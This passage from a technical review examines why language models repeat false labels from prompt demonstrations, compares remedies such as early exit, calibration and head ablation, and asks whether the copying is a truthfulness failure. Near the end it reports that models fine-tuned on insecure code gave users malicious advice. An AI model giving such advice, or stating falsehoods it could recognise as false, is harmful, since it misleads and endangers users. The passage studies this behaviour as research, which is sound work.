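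The rectifier worked better when it processed more demonstrations together. With a different retriever and half of the MRPC labels wrong, GPT-Neo scored 76.2% when the rectifier processed ten demonstrations at a time and 72.1% when it processed two.

*On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) proposes a filter based on perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. A correct example can also have high perplexity because its subject is unusual, so the method compares each example only with others of similar meaning and swaps it for a neighbour that looks more likely to be correct. This relies on most annotations being right. With permuted labels, the neighbours of a hostile review would all be labelled "Positive" too, so a swap would only replace one false label with another. Contrastive demonstrations, which keep the errors but mark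 them as wrong, also require knowing which examples are false.

### Order and warnings

Reordering a prompt takes less work than checking its labels. Liu recommends ending a prompt with a correctly labelled demonstration that adds variety, because in the repeated-label prompts one correct demonstration restored full accuracy when it came last but not when it came first.

All the test questions described dogs, so a model that just repeated the latest label would also have scored 100%. That model would have scored zero on descriptions of cats, but Liu did not report testing any after such a prompt.

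Liu also suggests monitoring the entropy of the labels in retrieved demonstrations:

$$H = -\sum_y q(y) \log_2 q(y)$$

where $q(y)$ is the share of demonstrations with label $y$. Eight "cat" labels have an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between "cat" and "dog" has 1 bit. The check would catch a repeated label but would miss flipped labels, which can be just as evenly split as correct ones.

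Another easy option is to warn the model. Ying, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Intuitive or Dependent?*, tested warnings on a related problem, where a passage contradicts what the model knows. They gave ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B multiple-choice questions, with or without a hint that the passage might be misleading. They measured how often a model kept its correct answer despite a misleading passage, and how often a correct passage helped it with a question it had previously got wrong.

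With the hint, the models chose the misleading answer less often, but they gave more invalid responses, such as "I don't know". This was especially true of Vicuna. Overall robustness scores hardly changed, but they count a refusal as a failure, and a user may prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. Warnings might work differently on false labels, because demonstrations set a pattern for the model to continue, while a misleading passage only states a wrong fact.

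### Early exit with a fallback

Halawi and colleagues used one exit layer for all questions. Wynn and colleagues instead let the model stop at any layer in its upper half, once its confidence reaches a threshold $\lambda$. If its confidence doesn't reach $\lambda$ at any of these layers, the system ignores the demonstrations and gives the zero-shot answer.

To choose $\lambda$, they compare the system's answer with the zero-shot answer:

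$$\ell_c = \ell(\text{answer with demonstrations}) - \ell(\text{zero-shot answer})$$

In classification, $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The difference is therefore 1 when the demonstrations turn a right answer into a wrong one, −1 when they correct a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. A statistical procedure uses a calibration set, half of it with permuted labels, to find a threshold at which the expected value of $\ell_c$ stays below a chosen tolerance with high probability.

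This guarantee covers the average over all prompts. Suppose a system's accuracy is 70% zero-shot, 85% after correct demonstrations and 60% after false ones. If both kinds of demonstrations are equally common, the average loss relative to zero-shot is (−0.15 + 0.10)/2 = −0.025. The system would meet even a tolerance of zero, although false demonstrations still lower its accuracy by 10 percentage points.

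An earlier approach sets negative losses to zero, so gains on some questions cannot offset losses on others. Wynn and colleagues kept the negative values, which let them run 53% fewer layers on average at a tolerance of 0.05. They recommend the earlier approach where protection against false demonstrations matters most, but neither approach gives a separate guarantee for prompts with false demonstrations.

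With some thresholds, early exit beat the full model when the demonstrations had permuted labels and kept at least 95% of the benefit of correct labels. Beating the full model is a low standard, since a one-point gain would meet it. In other cases, thresholds that gave more protection also lost more of the benefit.

The system may rarely use this fallback. When Google's T5-Large answered questions about passages, it fell back on the zero-shot answer for 3.0% of the misleading passages and 0.9% of the helpful ones, so it still relied on the passage in the other 97% of misleading cases. In the misleading cases where it did fall back, the zero-shot answer was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time.

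### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration corrects for a general preference for one label. In a common version, the experimenter replaces the question with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and divides by the resulting probabilities:

$$q(y) \propto \frac{p(y \mid \text{demonstrations}, x)}{p(y \mid \text{demonstrations}, \text{"N/A"})}$$

If the demonstrations make "cat" nine times as probable as "dog" for a meaningless input, dividing by these probabilities cancels that preference.

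Calibration improved Pythia-1B's recognition of dogs after prompts that repeated one label, but its effect varied by task. In Liu's other tests, calibration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% in arithmetic and left it at 0% on a negation task.

Calibration should help less with permuted labels, because a balanced set of them doesn't make the model favor one label overall. In a two-class task such as classifying film reviews, calibration moves the threshold between the labels but doesn't change which reviews the model ranks as more positive. Halawi and colleagues calibrated GPT-J's answers by a different method, and it still scored below chance on film reviews after demonstrations with flipped labels.

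Calibration can also lower accuracy when the demonstrations are correct. Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, tested it as a baseline for nine models on eight datasets. It lowered every model's average accuracy, by 0.8 to 4.6 points. Llama 3 8B had the largest drop, mostly because its accuracy on Financial PhraseBank fell from 75.8% to 44.0%.

### Contrasting late and early layers

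DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) amplifies what the late layers add, which early exit discards. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) designed it to make models more factual, on the premise that facts often emerge in the late layers. In their example, "Seattle" is probable throughout the model, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the late layers.

For each token it generates, DoLa selects an earlier layer $M$ from a chosen range, taking the one whose prediction differs most from that of the final layer $N$. It then gives each possible token $v$ a score:

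$$\text{score}(v) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(v)}{q_M(v)} & \text{if } q_N(v) \ge 0.1 \max_w q_N(w) \\[2mm] -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $q_N$ and $q_M$ are the probabilities at the two layers, and the softmax function turns the scores into new probabilities. The condition excludes tokens that have low probability at the final layer, since their ratios can be large by chance.

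DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's score on one of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice metrics from 40.6% to 63.8%. On GSM8K word problems, it lowered LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 10.8% to 10.5% but raised LLaMA-65B's from 51.2% to 54.0%.

If false labels take effect late, however, DoLa should make the copying worse. This invented example concerns a hostile review after flipped labels.

| Label | Layer $M$ | Final layer | Ratio | After DoLa |
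|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.66 |

The final layer still gives the right answer, but the false label, "Positive", has gained probability since layer $M$, so DoLa changes the answer to "Positive". DoLa's rule for choosing $M$ increases this risk because it picks the layer whose output differs most from the final layer's. The harm would be smaller if $M$ came so early that neither label was yet probable, because both would then have gained by a similar factor. This is a prediction from the formula, as Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on factual questions and reasoning, without false labels.

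Early exit has the opposite weakness. On questions that require knowledge, it may remove facts that only the late layers supply.

### Restraining attention heads

Zeroing all of GPT-J's late heads had almost the same effect as early exit. Zeroing only the five false induction heads is more selective, but the harm it did varied by task. On the hate speech dataset Ethos, the ablation would help overall only if more than 71% of prompts had permuted labels. Jiao and colleagues tested ablating vulnerability or susceptible heads with one corrupted demonstration, and this helped some models much more than others.

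*Whispers that Shake Foundations* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to questions with false premises, such as why Einstein won the Nobel Prize in chemistry. It attributes the errors to a small set of attention heads that disturb the model's retrieval of knowledge. Constraining about 1% of all heads while the model answered improved its performance by nearly 20%.

The five heads in GPT-J also make up about 1% of that model's heads, but the mechanisms in the two studies are not necessarily the same. A false premise is part of the question itself, with no series of wrong answers to copy, so a head that matches the question with labelled examples of the same class would have nothing to match.

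It is also possible to change how sharply heads focus without removing any. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) studies the temperature $\tau$ in the formula for attention:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{s_{i,m}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{i,j}$ measures how well token $j$ matches token $i$. A label whose score is 2 higher than another's gets 7.4 times as much attention at a temperature of 1 and 2.7 times as much at a temperature of 2. The paper uses noisy labels as a test case because they contradict patterns in the training text. A higher temperature would weaken the matching of classes whether the labels are true or false, so this remedy also needs testing with correct demonstrations.

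### Training the heads

Cho and colleagues train the heads that read labels instead of removing them. Their method, attention behaviour fine-tuning, selects heads that put much of their attention on the demonstration labels and gives each one the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = A \sum_{i \in I^-} \alpha_i + B \sum_{i \in I^+} (1 - \alpha_i)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the attention from the last token to label $i$. The set $I^+$ contains the labels that match the right answer to the question, and $I^-$ contains the others. The loss penalises attention to wrong answers and rewards attention to right ones, with weights $A$ and $B$. Training changes only the matrices that determine where the heads attend, and it needs only 512 prompts with four demonstrations each.

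After training, Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on eight datasets rose from 66.6% to 80.2%. But in a comparison of four models, average accuracy on datasets outside the training task was 1.7 to 10.3 points lower than that of the original models.

It is unclear how this training would affect the copying of false labels. For a question about a hostile review, a head could lower its loss either by attending to the labels that follow other hostile reviews or by attending to the word "Negative" wherever it appears. These are the same tokens when the labels are correct. When the labels are flipped, a head that matched the reviews would attend to "Positive" and copy the error, but a head that matched the word would still attend to "Negative".

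One of the study's tests bears on this question but cannot settle it. When the right label was missing from the demonstrations, accuracy was 13.5% before training. After training, it exceeded the trained model's zero-shot accuracy of 55.7%, and the heads put almost no attention on the labels. But with that label missing, no demonstration belonged to the question's class, so both kinds of head would have had nothing to attend to.

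Training can also strengthen the influence of demonstrations. Symbol tuning, which Jerry Wei and others proposed in 2023, fine-tunes a model on demonstrations that use arbitrary symbols as labels, so the model has to learn from the prompt which label goes with which input. This should help users with unusual labels, but it may also make a model more likely to follow false labels.

### Users who redefine labels on purpose

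A company might label reviews "Positive" when they report a fault, as doctors call a test positive when it finds a disease. Its prompt could be identical to one whose labels were flipped by mistake. A remedy that uses only the prompt must treat both the same way, so in a two-class task it would lose as much accuracy for the company as it gained for someone who had flipped the labels by mistake. Early exit nearly doubled GPT-J's accuracy on film reviews with flipped labels, but by the company's definition, accuracy would have fallen from about 66% to 37%.

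Layer-by-layer predictions can help to detect unusual prompts, but they do not reveal whether the user meant the prompt to be unusual.

Users can remove the ambiguity by stating in the instruction what each label means. Wynn and colleagues used words such as "river" and "stone" as labels and defined each one in the instruction, so a demonstration with permuted labels contradicted the prompt's definitions. Their fallback drops the demonstrations but keeps the instruction, so it would preserve a new meaning stated in the instruction but lose one shown only in the demonstrations.

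Ying and colleagues illustrate the same problem with the example of a user who gives π a new value. They tried role instructions that told a model to rely only on the prompt or mainly on its memory. The instructions could change what the model relied on, but models differed widely in how well they adapted. The user must also choose which instruction to give, so this method is little help to someone who does not know that the labels are wrong.

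### Gains and losses compared

The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. The break-even share is the proportion of prompts that must contain false demonstrations for the remedy to raise average accuracy. A dash means no comparable measurement is available. The rows differ in model, scoring and kind of false demonstration, so they cannot be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Model and task | After false demonstrations | After correct demonstrations | Break-even share |
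|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, film reviews | +43.0 | −2.1 | 5% |
| No demonstrations | GPT-J, TREC (random labels) | −6.5 | −27.6 | Never pays off |
| Rectification | GPT-Neo, MRPC (half wrong) | +14.9 | +0.8 | Always pays off |
| Rectification | GPT-Neo, hate speech (half wrong) | +13.7 | −1.5 | 10% |
| Selection | GPT-Neo, hate speech (half wrong) | +7.4 | −4.2 | 36% |
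| Correct demonstration placed last | Descriptions of dogs (one repeated label) | +100 | — | — |
| Warning | False labels | — | — | — |
| Early exit | GPT-J, 14 datasets | +10.3 | −1.5 | 13% |
| Contextual calibration | Pythia-1B, descriptions of dogs (one repeated label) | +60 | — | — |
| Contextual calibration | Nine models, eight datasets | — | −0.8 to −4.6 | — |
| DoLa | False labels | — | — | — |
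| Zeroing all late heads | GPT-J, 14 datasets | +10.2 | −1.1 | 10% |
| Zeroing five heads | GPT-J, DBPedia | +9.9 | +2.1 | Always pays off |
| Zeroing five heads | GPT-J, Ethos | +2.4 | −6.0 | 71% |
| Attention behaviour fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B, trained tasks | — | +13.6 | — |
| Attention behaviour fine-tuning | Four models, other tasks | — | −1.7 to −10.3 | — |

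## Truthfulness failure or correct in-context learning

Suppose a prompt labels several hostile reviews "Positive", and the model then gives a new hostile review the same label. This can be described as a failure of truthfulness, in which the model represents the right answer but outputs a falsehood, or as correct in-context learning, in which the demonstrations redefine the task so that "Positive" is the right continuation.

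### The case for a failure

The best evidence for a truthfulness failure is how well models perform without demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled most film reviews correctly from an instruction alone, but demonstrations with flipped labels lowered its accuracy. GPT-J's middle layers also still favoured the true labels on film reviews, although decoding alone cannot establish what a model knows.

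Halawi and colleagues describe the problem as learning too much from the prompt. A model should infer what the user is trying to do, but it also learns the pattern of the user's mistakes and repeats it.

On this view, even perfectly consistent labels can be mistakes. Halawi and colleagues point out that people often make systematic mistakes. An inexperienced programmer might always use the wrong method name, which in effect permutes the method names in a prompt to a code-completion model, but would still want code that works.

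### The case for a redefined task

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. If an annotator labels nine reviews in ten correctly and makes errors at random, the chance that forty consecutive labels are all wrong is 1 in $10^{40}$. A reversed labeling rule explains a prompt with forty wrong labels far better than random error does, and it predicts that the next label will also be reversed. That prediction is equally good if someone reversed the labels by accidentally swapping two spreadsheet columns, so the best prediction of the next label can repeat a mistake.

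Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give this idea a mathematical form. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that determines how its text continues. To predict the next word, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the likely concept links names to nationalities, so "Marie Curie was" should continue with "Polish". For a set of separate concepts, the prediction is

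$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concept}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of demonstrations grows, the most likely output becomes the correct one for the prompt's concept. The proof requires the concept to differ from its rivals by enough to outweigh the noise from joining unrelated examples. It also assumes that the model has fitted its training data perfectly and that the concept is one of those that generated the data.

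Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small models trained on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text. This matters for flipped labels because few real documents call hostile reviews "Positive". The Bayesian account therefore applies to flipped labels only if the model has some general concept of swapped or arbitrary labels that it can combine with what it knows about reviews. Xie and colleagues suggest that models might handle some new concepts by recombining familiar parts, but they did not test flipped labels.

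### A worked example

A small calculation shows how quickly false demonstrations could change a Bayesian learner's answers. Suppose the task has two labels and the learner considers three rules: the labels are true with 10% errors, permuted with 10% errors, or random. The learner initially gives these rules probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001. It then sees four demonstrations, all with the wrong label.

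| Rule | Prior | Chance of one wrong label | Chance of four | Prior × chance of four | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.998 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000998 | 0.12 |
| Permuted labels | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.6561 | 0.0006561 | 0.80 |
| Random labels | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0000625 | 0.08 |

The posterior is each product divided by the sum of all three. To predict the next label, the learner weights each rule by its posterior:

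$$p(\text{wrong label}) = 0.12 \times 0.1 + 0.80 \times 0.9 + 0.08 \times 0.5 \approx 0.77$$

The same calculation gives 0.10 with no demonstrations, 0.44 with three and 0.90 with eight. So a learner that starts out almost certain of the ordinary meaning would switch to the flipped label after four demonstrations.

Every wrong label multiplies the odds of "permuted" against "true" by nine, so the exact prior matters less than one might expect. Even if the prior for permuted labels were one in a million, "permuted" would become more likely than "true" after seven wrong labels. A low prior alone therefore cannot explain why a model still resists the reversed rule after dozens of demonstrations.

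The lower accuracy that Halawi and colleagues found with half-correct labels, however, does not by itself refute the Bayesian account. With twenty true and twenty wrong labels, "true" and "permuted" explain the prompt equally badly, and "random" becomes about 750,000 times as probable as "true". The learner then gives each label a probability of almost exactly 0.5. If it calculated perfectly and always chose the likelier label, it would still be right, because "true" remains 998 times as probable as "permuted". But the true label would lead by only about one in a million, and a tiny error could reverse that.

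### How closely real models follow the account

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, developed a Bayesian account that also covers wrong labels. Their learner gets evidence from the labels and also from the inputs, which the example above leaves out. A few film reviews can identify the task as sentiment classification even if their labels are wrong, so accuracy may not drop at first. With more demonstrations, the learner begins to fit the wrong labels and accuracy falls. Lin and Lee report this pattern in Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4. They argue that earlier studies, including Min and colleagues', missed it by using too few demonstrations.

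Bigelow and colleagues fitted a Bayesian formula to the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their model, the log odds of the demonstrated behaviour after $N$ demonstrations are

$$\log \frac{p(\text{demonstrated})}{p(\text{other})} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the model's initial leaning and $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence. If $\alpha$ is zero, every demonstration counts equally, as in the worked example. A larger $\alpha$ makes each further demonstration count for less. With the example's values ($b \approx -6.9$ and $\gamma \approx 2.2$), the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than not after about 3 demonstrations when $\alpha = 0$ and about 10 when $\alpha = 0.5$.

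In five tests that used demonstrations to make the model adopt a persona, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out results. Bigelow and colleagues report similar results for permuted sentiment labels. However, they fitted the formula to average behaviour, and many processes could produce the same S-shaped curve. The discount also departs from the simple Bayesian calculation, in which the fortieth independent demonstration provides as much evidence as the first.

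Some models do worse than the Bayesian account suggests they should. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reversed the answers in a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. A model that can solve the original task only has to swap "Yes" and "No", but demonstrations alone still worked very poorly, while fine-tuning worked much better. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024), however, argues that the way models adapt to flipped labels is consistent with the Bayesian account.

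A stricter test uses the fact that a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift on average. In the worked example, the learner gives the wrong label a probability of 0.442 after three wrong demonstrations. If the fourth label is also wrong, this rises to 0.772, and if the fourth label is right, it falls to 0.181. Weighted by the learner's own probabilities for the two outcomes, the average is unchanged:

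$$0.442 \times 0.772 + 0.558 \times 0.181 \approx 0.442$$

This is called the martingale property, and it must hold for a Bayesian learner when the order of the examples carries no information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of it in three experiments and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Order effects like those in Liu's experiments are also hard to reconcile with an exact Bayesian learner.

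These findings rule out exact Bayesian inference more clearly than they rule out approximate Bayesian inference. Accuracy also varied by 10 to 40% between orderings of the same four examples in the small models that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial text. The argument that demonstrations redefine the task does not depend on exact Bayesian inference, because a model can correctly infer that it should continue a reversed pattern and still give too much weight to the most recent label.

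### What the letters "A" and "B" show

When Halawi and colleagues replaced the flipped labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", early exit no longer beat chance. This suggests that the middle layers still reflected the ordinary meaning of the original words. But a Bayesian learner would also treat the two prompts differently, because it would start out strongly expecting "Positive" to go with praise and have no such expectation about "A". If the middle layers reflect this expectation before the demonstrations have had their full effect, those layers should give the correct word a higher probability than the incorrect one, but give the two letters about equal probability.

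Accuracy also fell in the late layers when the labels were letters, although labelling a hostile review "A" is not false. A shift towards the prompt's labels in the late layers is therefore not enough to show a failure of truthfulness.

### Whether intermediate layers can refute a Bayesian account

Liu argues that no Bayesian posterior, under any prior, computes the correct answer in a single pass and then discards it. Liu therefore takes the logit-lens results for Llama-3.2-1B as evidence that retrieving a label from the prompt overrides the model's understanding of the question.

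Xie and colleagues, however, make a claim about which outputs follow from which prompts, and the order of the calculation is a separate matter. A program could compute the posterior from the worked example in two steps. It starts with the prior, which gives log odds of 6.9 in favour of "true" against "permuted". It then subtracts 2.2 for each of the four wrong labels:

$$6.9 - 4 \times 2.2 = -1.9$$

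The program's first step produces the true label, and its second step flips it. The program therefore seems to compute the right answer and then discard it, even though its output is exactly Bayesian.

Intermediate states can still count against a more specific theory. For example, a change of rule at layer 14 would refute the claim that a model settles on a rule by layer 12 and only applies it afterwards. Bigelow and colleagues draw a similar distinction between describing a model's behaviour, the algorithm that drives it and the mechanism that implements the algorithm. Liu states elsewhere in the same paper that the work doesn't contest Bayesian descriptions at the computational level, which fits poorly with the stronger claim about any prior.

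Liu's test with nonsense labels is more relevant, because it concerns outputs. Models strongly preferred those labels to "dog". Liu expects a Bayesian learner to find such labels uninformative and return to ordinary answers. That follows only if the learner doesn't consider that a task might have arbitrary labels. A learner that starts out treating every rate of nonsense labels as equally likely, and sees eight out of eight, should give a 9/10 probability that the next label is nonsense too.

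Qwen3-8B's sudden drop in accuracy on dogs when the eighth label also became "cat" may have a similar explanation. A single "dog" label is strong evidence against the rule that every answer is "cat". Without that label, the rule fits every example in the prompt, so even smooth Bayesian updating can produce an abrupt change.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Calling the copied label a failure can mean that the output is false or that it contradicts what the model believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate the two. In their definitions, for every statement $S$,

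$$\text{truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow S \text{ is true}, \qquad \text{honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

A system with false beliefs can be honest without being truthful. Checking truthfulness requires knowing what a statement means and whether it is true. Checking honesty also requires knowing what the system believes. Evans and colleagues think it is unclear what beliefs, if any, models such as GPT-3 have, so they propose truthfulness as the main standard.

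Whether a copied error is untruthful depends on the kind of output, as these invented cases show.

| Output after false demonstrations | With ordinary meanings | Could the prompt make it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" for a hostile review | False | Yes, by redefining one word |
| "The capital of Japan is Seoul", after a list of wrong capitals | False | Only if the text is a game or fiction |
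| A call to a method that does not exist | Not a statement, but the program fails | Only if the program defines that method |

A classification label is the easiest of these to redefine because it is often little more than a code, so whether it is false depends on the user's purpose. A full sentence about Japan is harder to reinterpret, since several ordinary words would have to change their meaning or the reader would have to know that the text is not an assertion.

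Buggy code does not fit the definition of truthfulness well, because a line of code is not a claim about the world. Copying a bug is a failure to help the user, and it becomes a matter of truthfulness only if the model also outputs a claim that the code works. Buggy code is also the case in which redefinition is least plausible, because a mistaken method name in the prompt does not change which methods exist when the program runs.

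Judging whether a model is honest in these cases requires a way to assign it beliefs. Evans and colleagues expect a good method to assign beliefs that predict what a system does where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. Llama's accuracy on film reviews without demonstrations is evidence for the first criterion, and answers decoded from GPT-J's middle layers are weaker evidence for the second. Neither model yet has both kinds of support, so the claim that either is dishonest is much less secure than the claim that it gives a wrong label.

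Evans and colleagues also define a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. If the user wanted ordinary sentiment labels, Llama's copied answers could qualify, because the model usually labels such reviews correctly by itself. But negligence also depends on the information the system had, which here includes eight demonstrations that all suggested another use of the words. *Truthful AI* reserves the term "lie" for falsehoods strongly selected to benefit the speaker, so the copied labels are not lies in that sense.

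### Spread beyond the demonstrated task

A redefined label should affect only the task that uses it. If film reviews with flipped labels also led a model to misname capital cities or give unsafe medical advice, a new meaning for "Positive" could not explain those answers.

Fine-tuning can have such broad effects. Betley et al. (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that training models on insecure code made them behave badly in unrelated ways, for example by giving users malicious advice. Giving a benign reason for the code in the training data, such as a lesson on computer security, prevented the bad behavior, which suggests that the models had learned something about the purpose behind the code as well as how to write it.

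Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this result does not show that false demonstrations in a prompt would spread in the same way. The persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues are closer to that case because they used only prompts and activation changes. Demonstrations of psychopathic answers, for instance, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer new questions in the same manner. But the new questions came from the same collection and had the same yes-or-no format, so the experiments do not measure effects on other tasks.

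If false labels on film reviews also led a model to answer unrelated questions wrongly, such as one about Japan's capital, this would be strong evidence against the idea that the model had only redefined the review task. It would also strengthen the case for a truthfulness failure, because the question about Japan's capital keeps its ordinary meaning after a list of reviews. But the result could still fit the Bayesian account. The model might infer that the prompt's author is careless or deliberately wrong and predict more errors from that author on every subject. It would then be predicting the author's text correctly while failing to tell the user the truth.

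Errors confined to the task would be consistent with a local redefinition but would not prove one, because an attention head that copies labels by matching classes would also not change the answers to questions about capitals.

### Prompts that would separate the explanations

Most prompts with flipped labels don't state what the user wants, so the same answer can count as obedience or as error. Changing the instruction while keeping the demonstrations fixed would remove much of this ambiguity. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

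| Addition to the flipped prompt | If the model was following a redefinition | If the model copies despite the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The labels may be mistaken. Use the ordinary meanings." | It returns to the true labels | It keeps giving flipped labels |
| "Here, 'Positive' means that the critic disliked the film." | It gives flipped labels more consistently | It changes little, as it already copies |
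| After the label: "Did this critic like the film?" | "No", although the label was "Positive" | Either answer is possible |
| A question on an unrelated subject | It answers normally | It answers normally, unless the errors spread |

The warning needs careful wording, because a model could ignore a vague one and still be reasoning well. In the worked example, a statement that the labels contain many errors might raise the expected error rate from 10 to 40%. After four wrong demonstrations, the learner would still put 99% of its probability on the true rule. After forty, it would switch to the permuted rule anyway, because forty wrong labels out of forty are extremely unlikely at a 40% error rate. The instruction to use ordinary meanings avoids this problem because it specifies the right answer regardless of what caused the errors.

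Existing experiments give only partial guidance. Ying and colleagues tested warnings about misleading passages rather than false labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* added instructions to prompts with flipped labels, using datasets that included financial news, hate speech and medical questions. Some of the instructions helped models follow the reversed rule. This shows that stating the task can change how much weight models give the demonstrations, but the experiment pushed models towards the flipped labels rather than away from them.

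The follow-up question resembles truthfulness amplification, Evans and colleagues' term for questioning a system about an earlier statement to find out whether it was misleading. If a model labels a review "Positive" and then correctly explains that the critic hated the film, it has used the label as a code. If it says instead that the critic liked the film, its explanation is false even if "Positive" has been redefined.

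Decoding the middle layers during these tests would be a useful control. When the user explicitly redefines the labels, the flipped label is the correct answer. If the original label still led in the middle layers and lost its lead later, the same pattern in a prompt that flips the labels without explanation would not be evidence of untruthfulness. If the pattern appeared only without the redefinition, there would be stronger evidence of a conflict between a right answer and a copied one.
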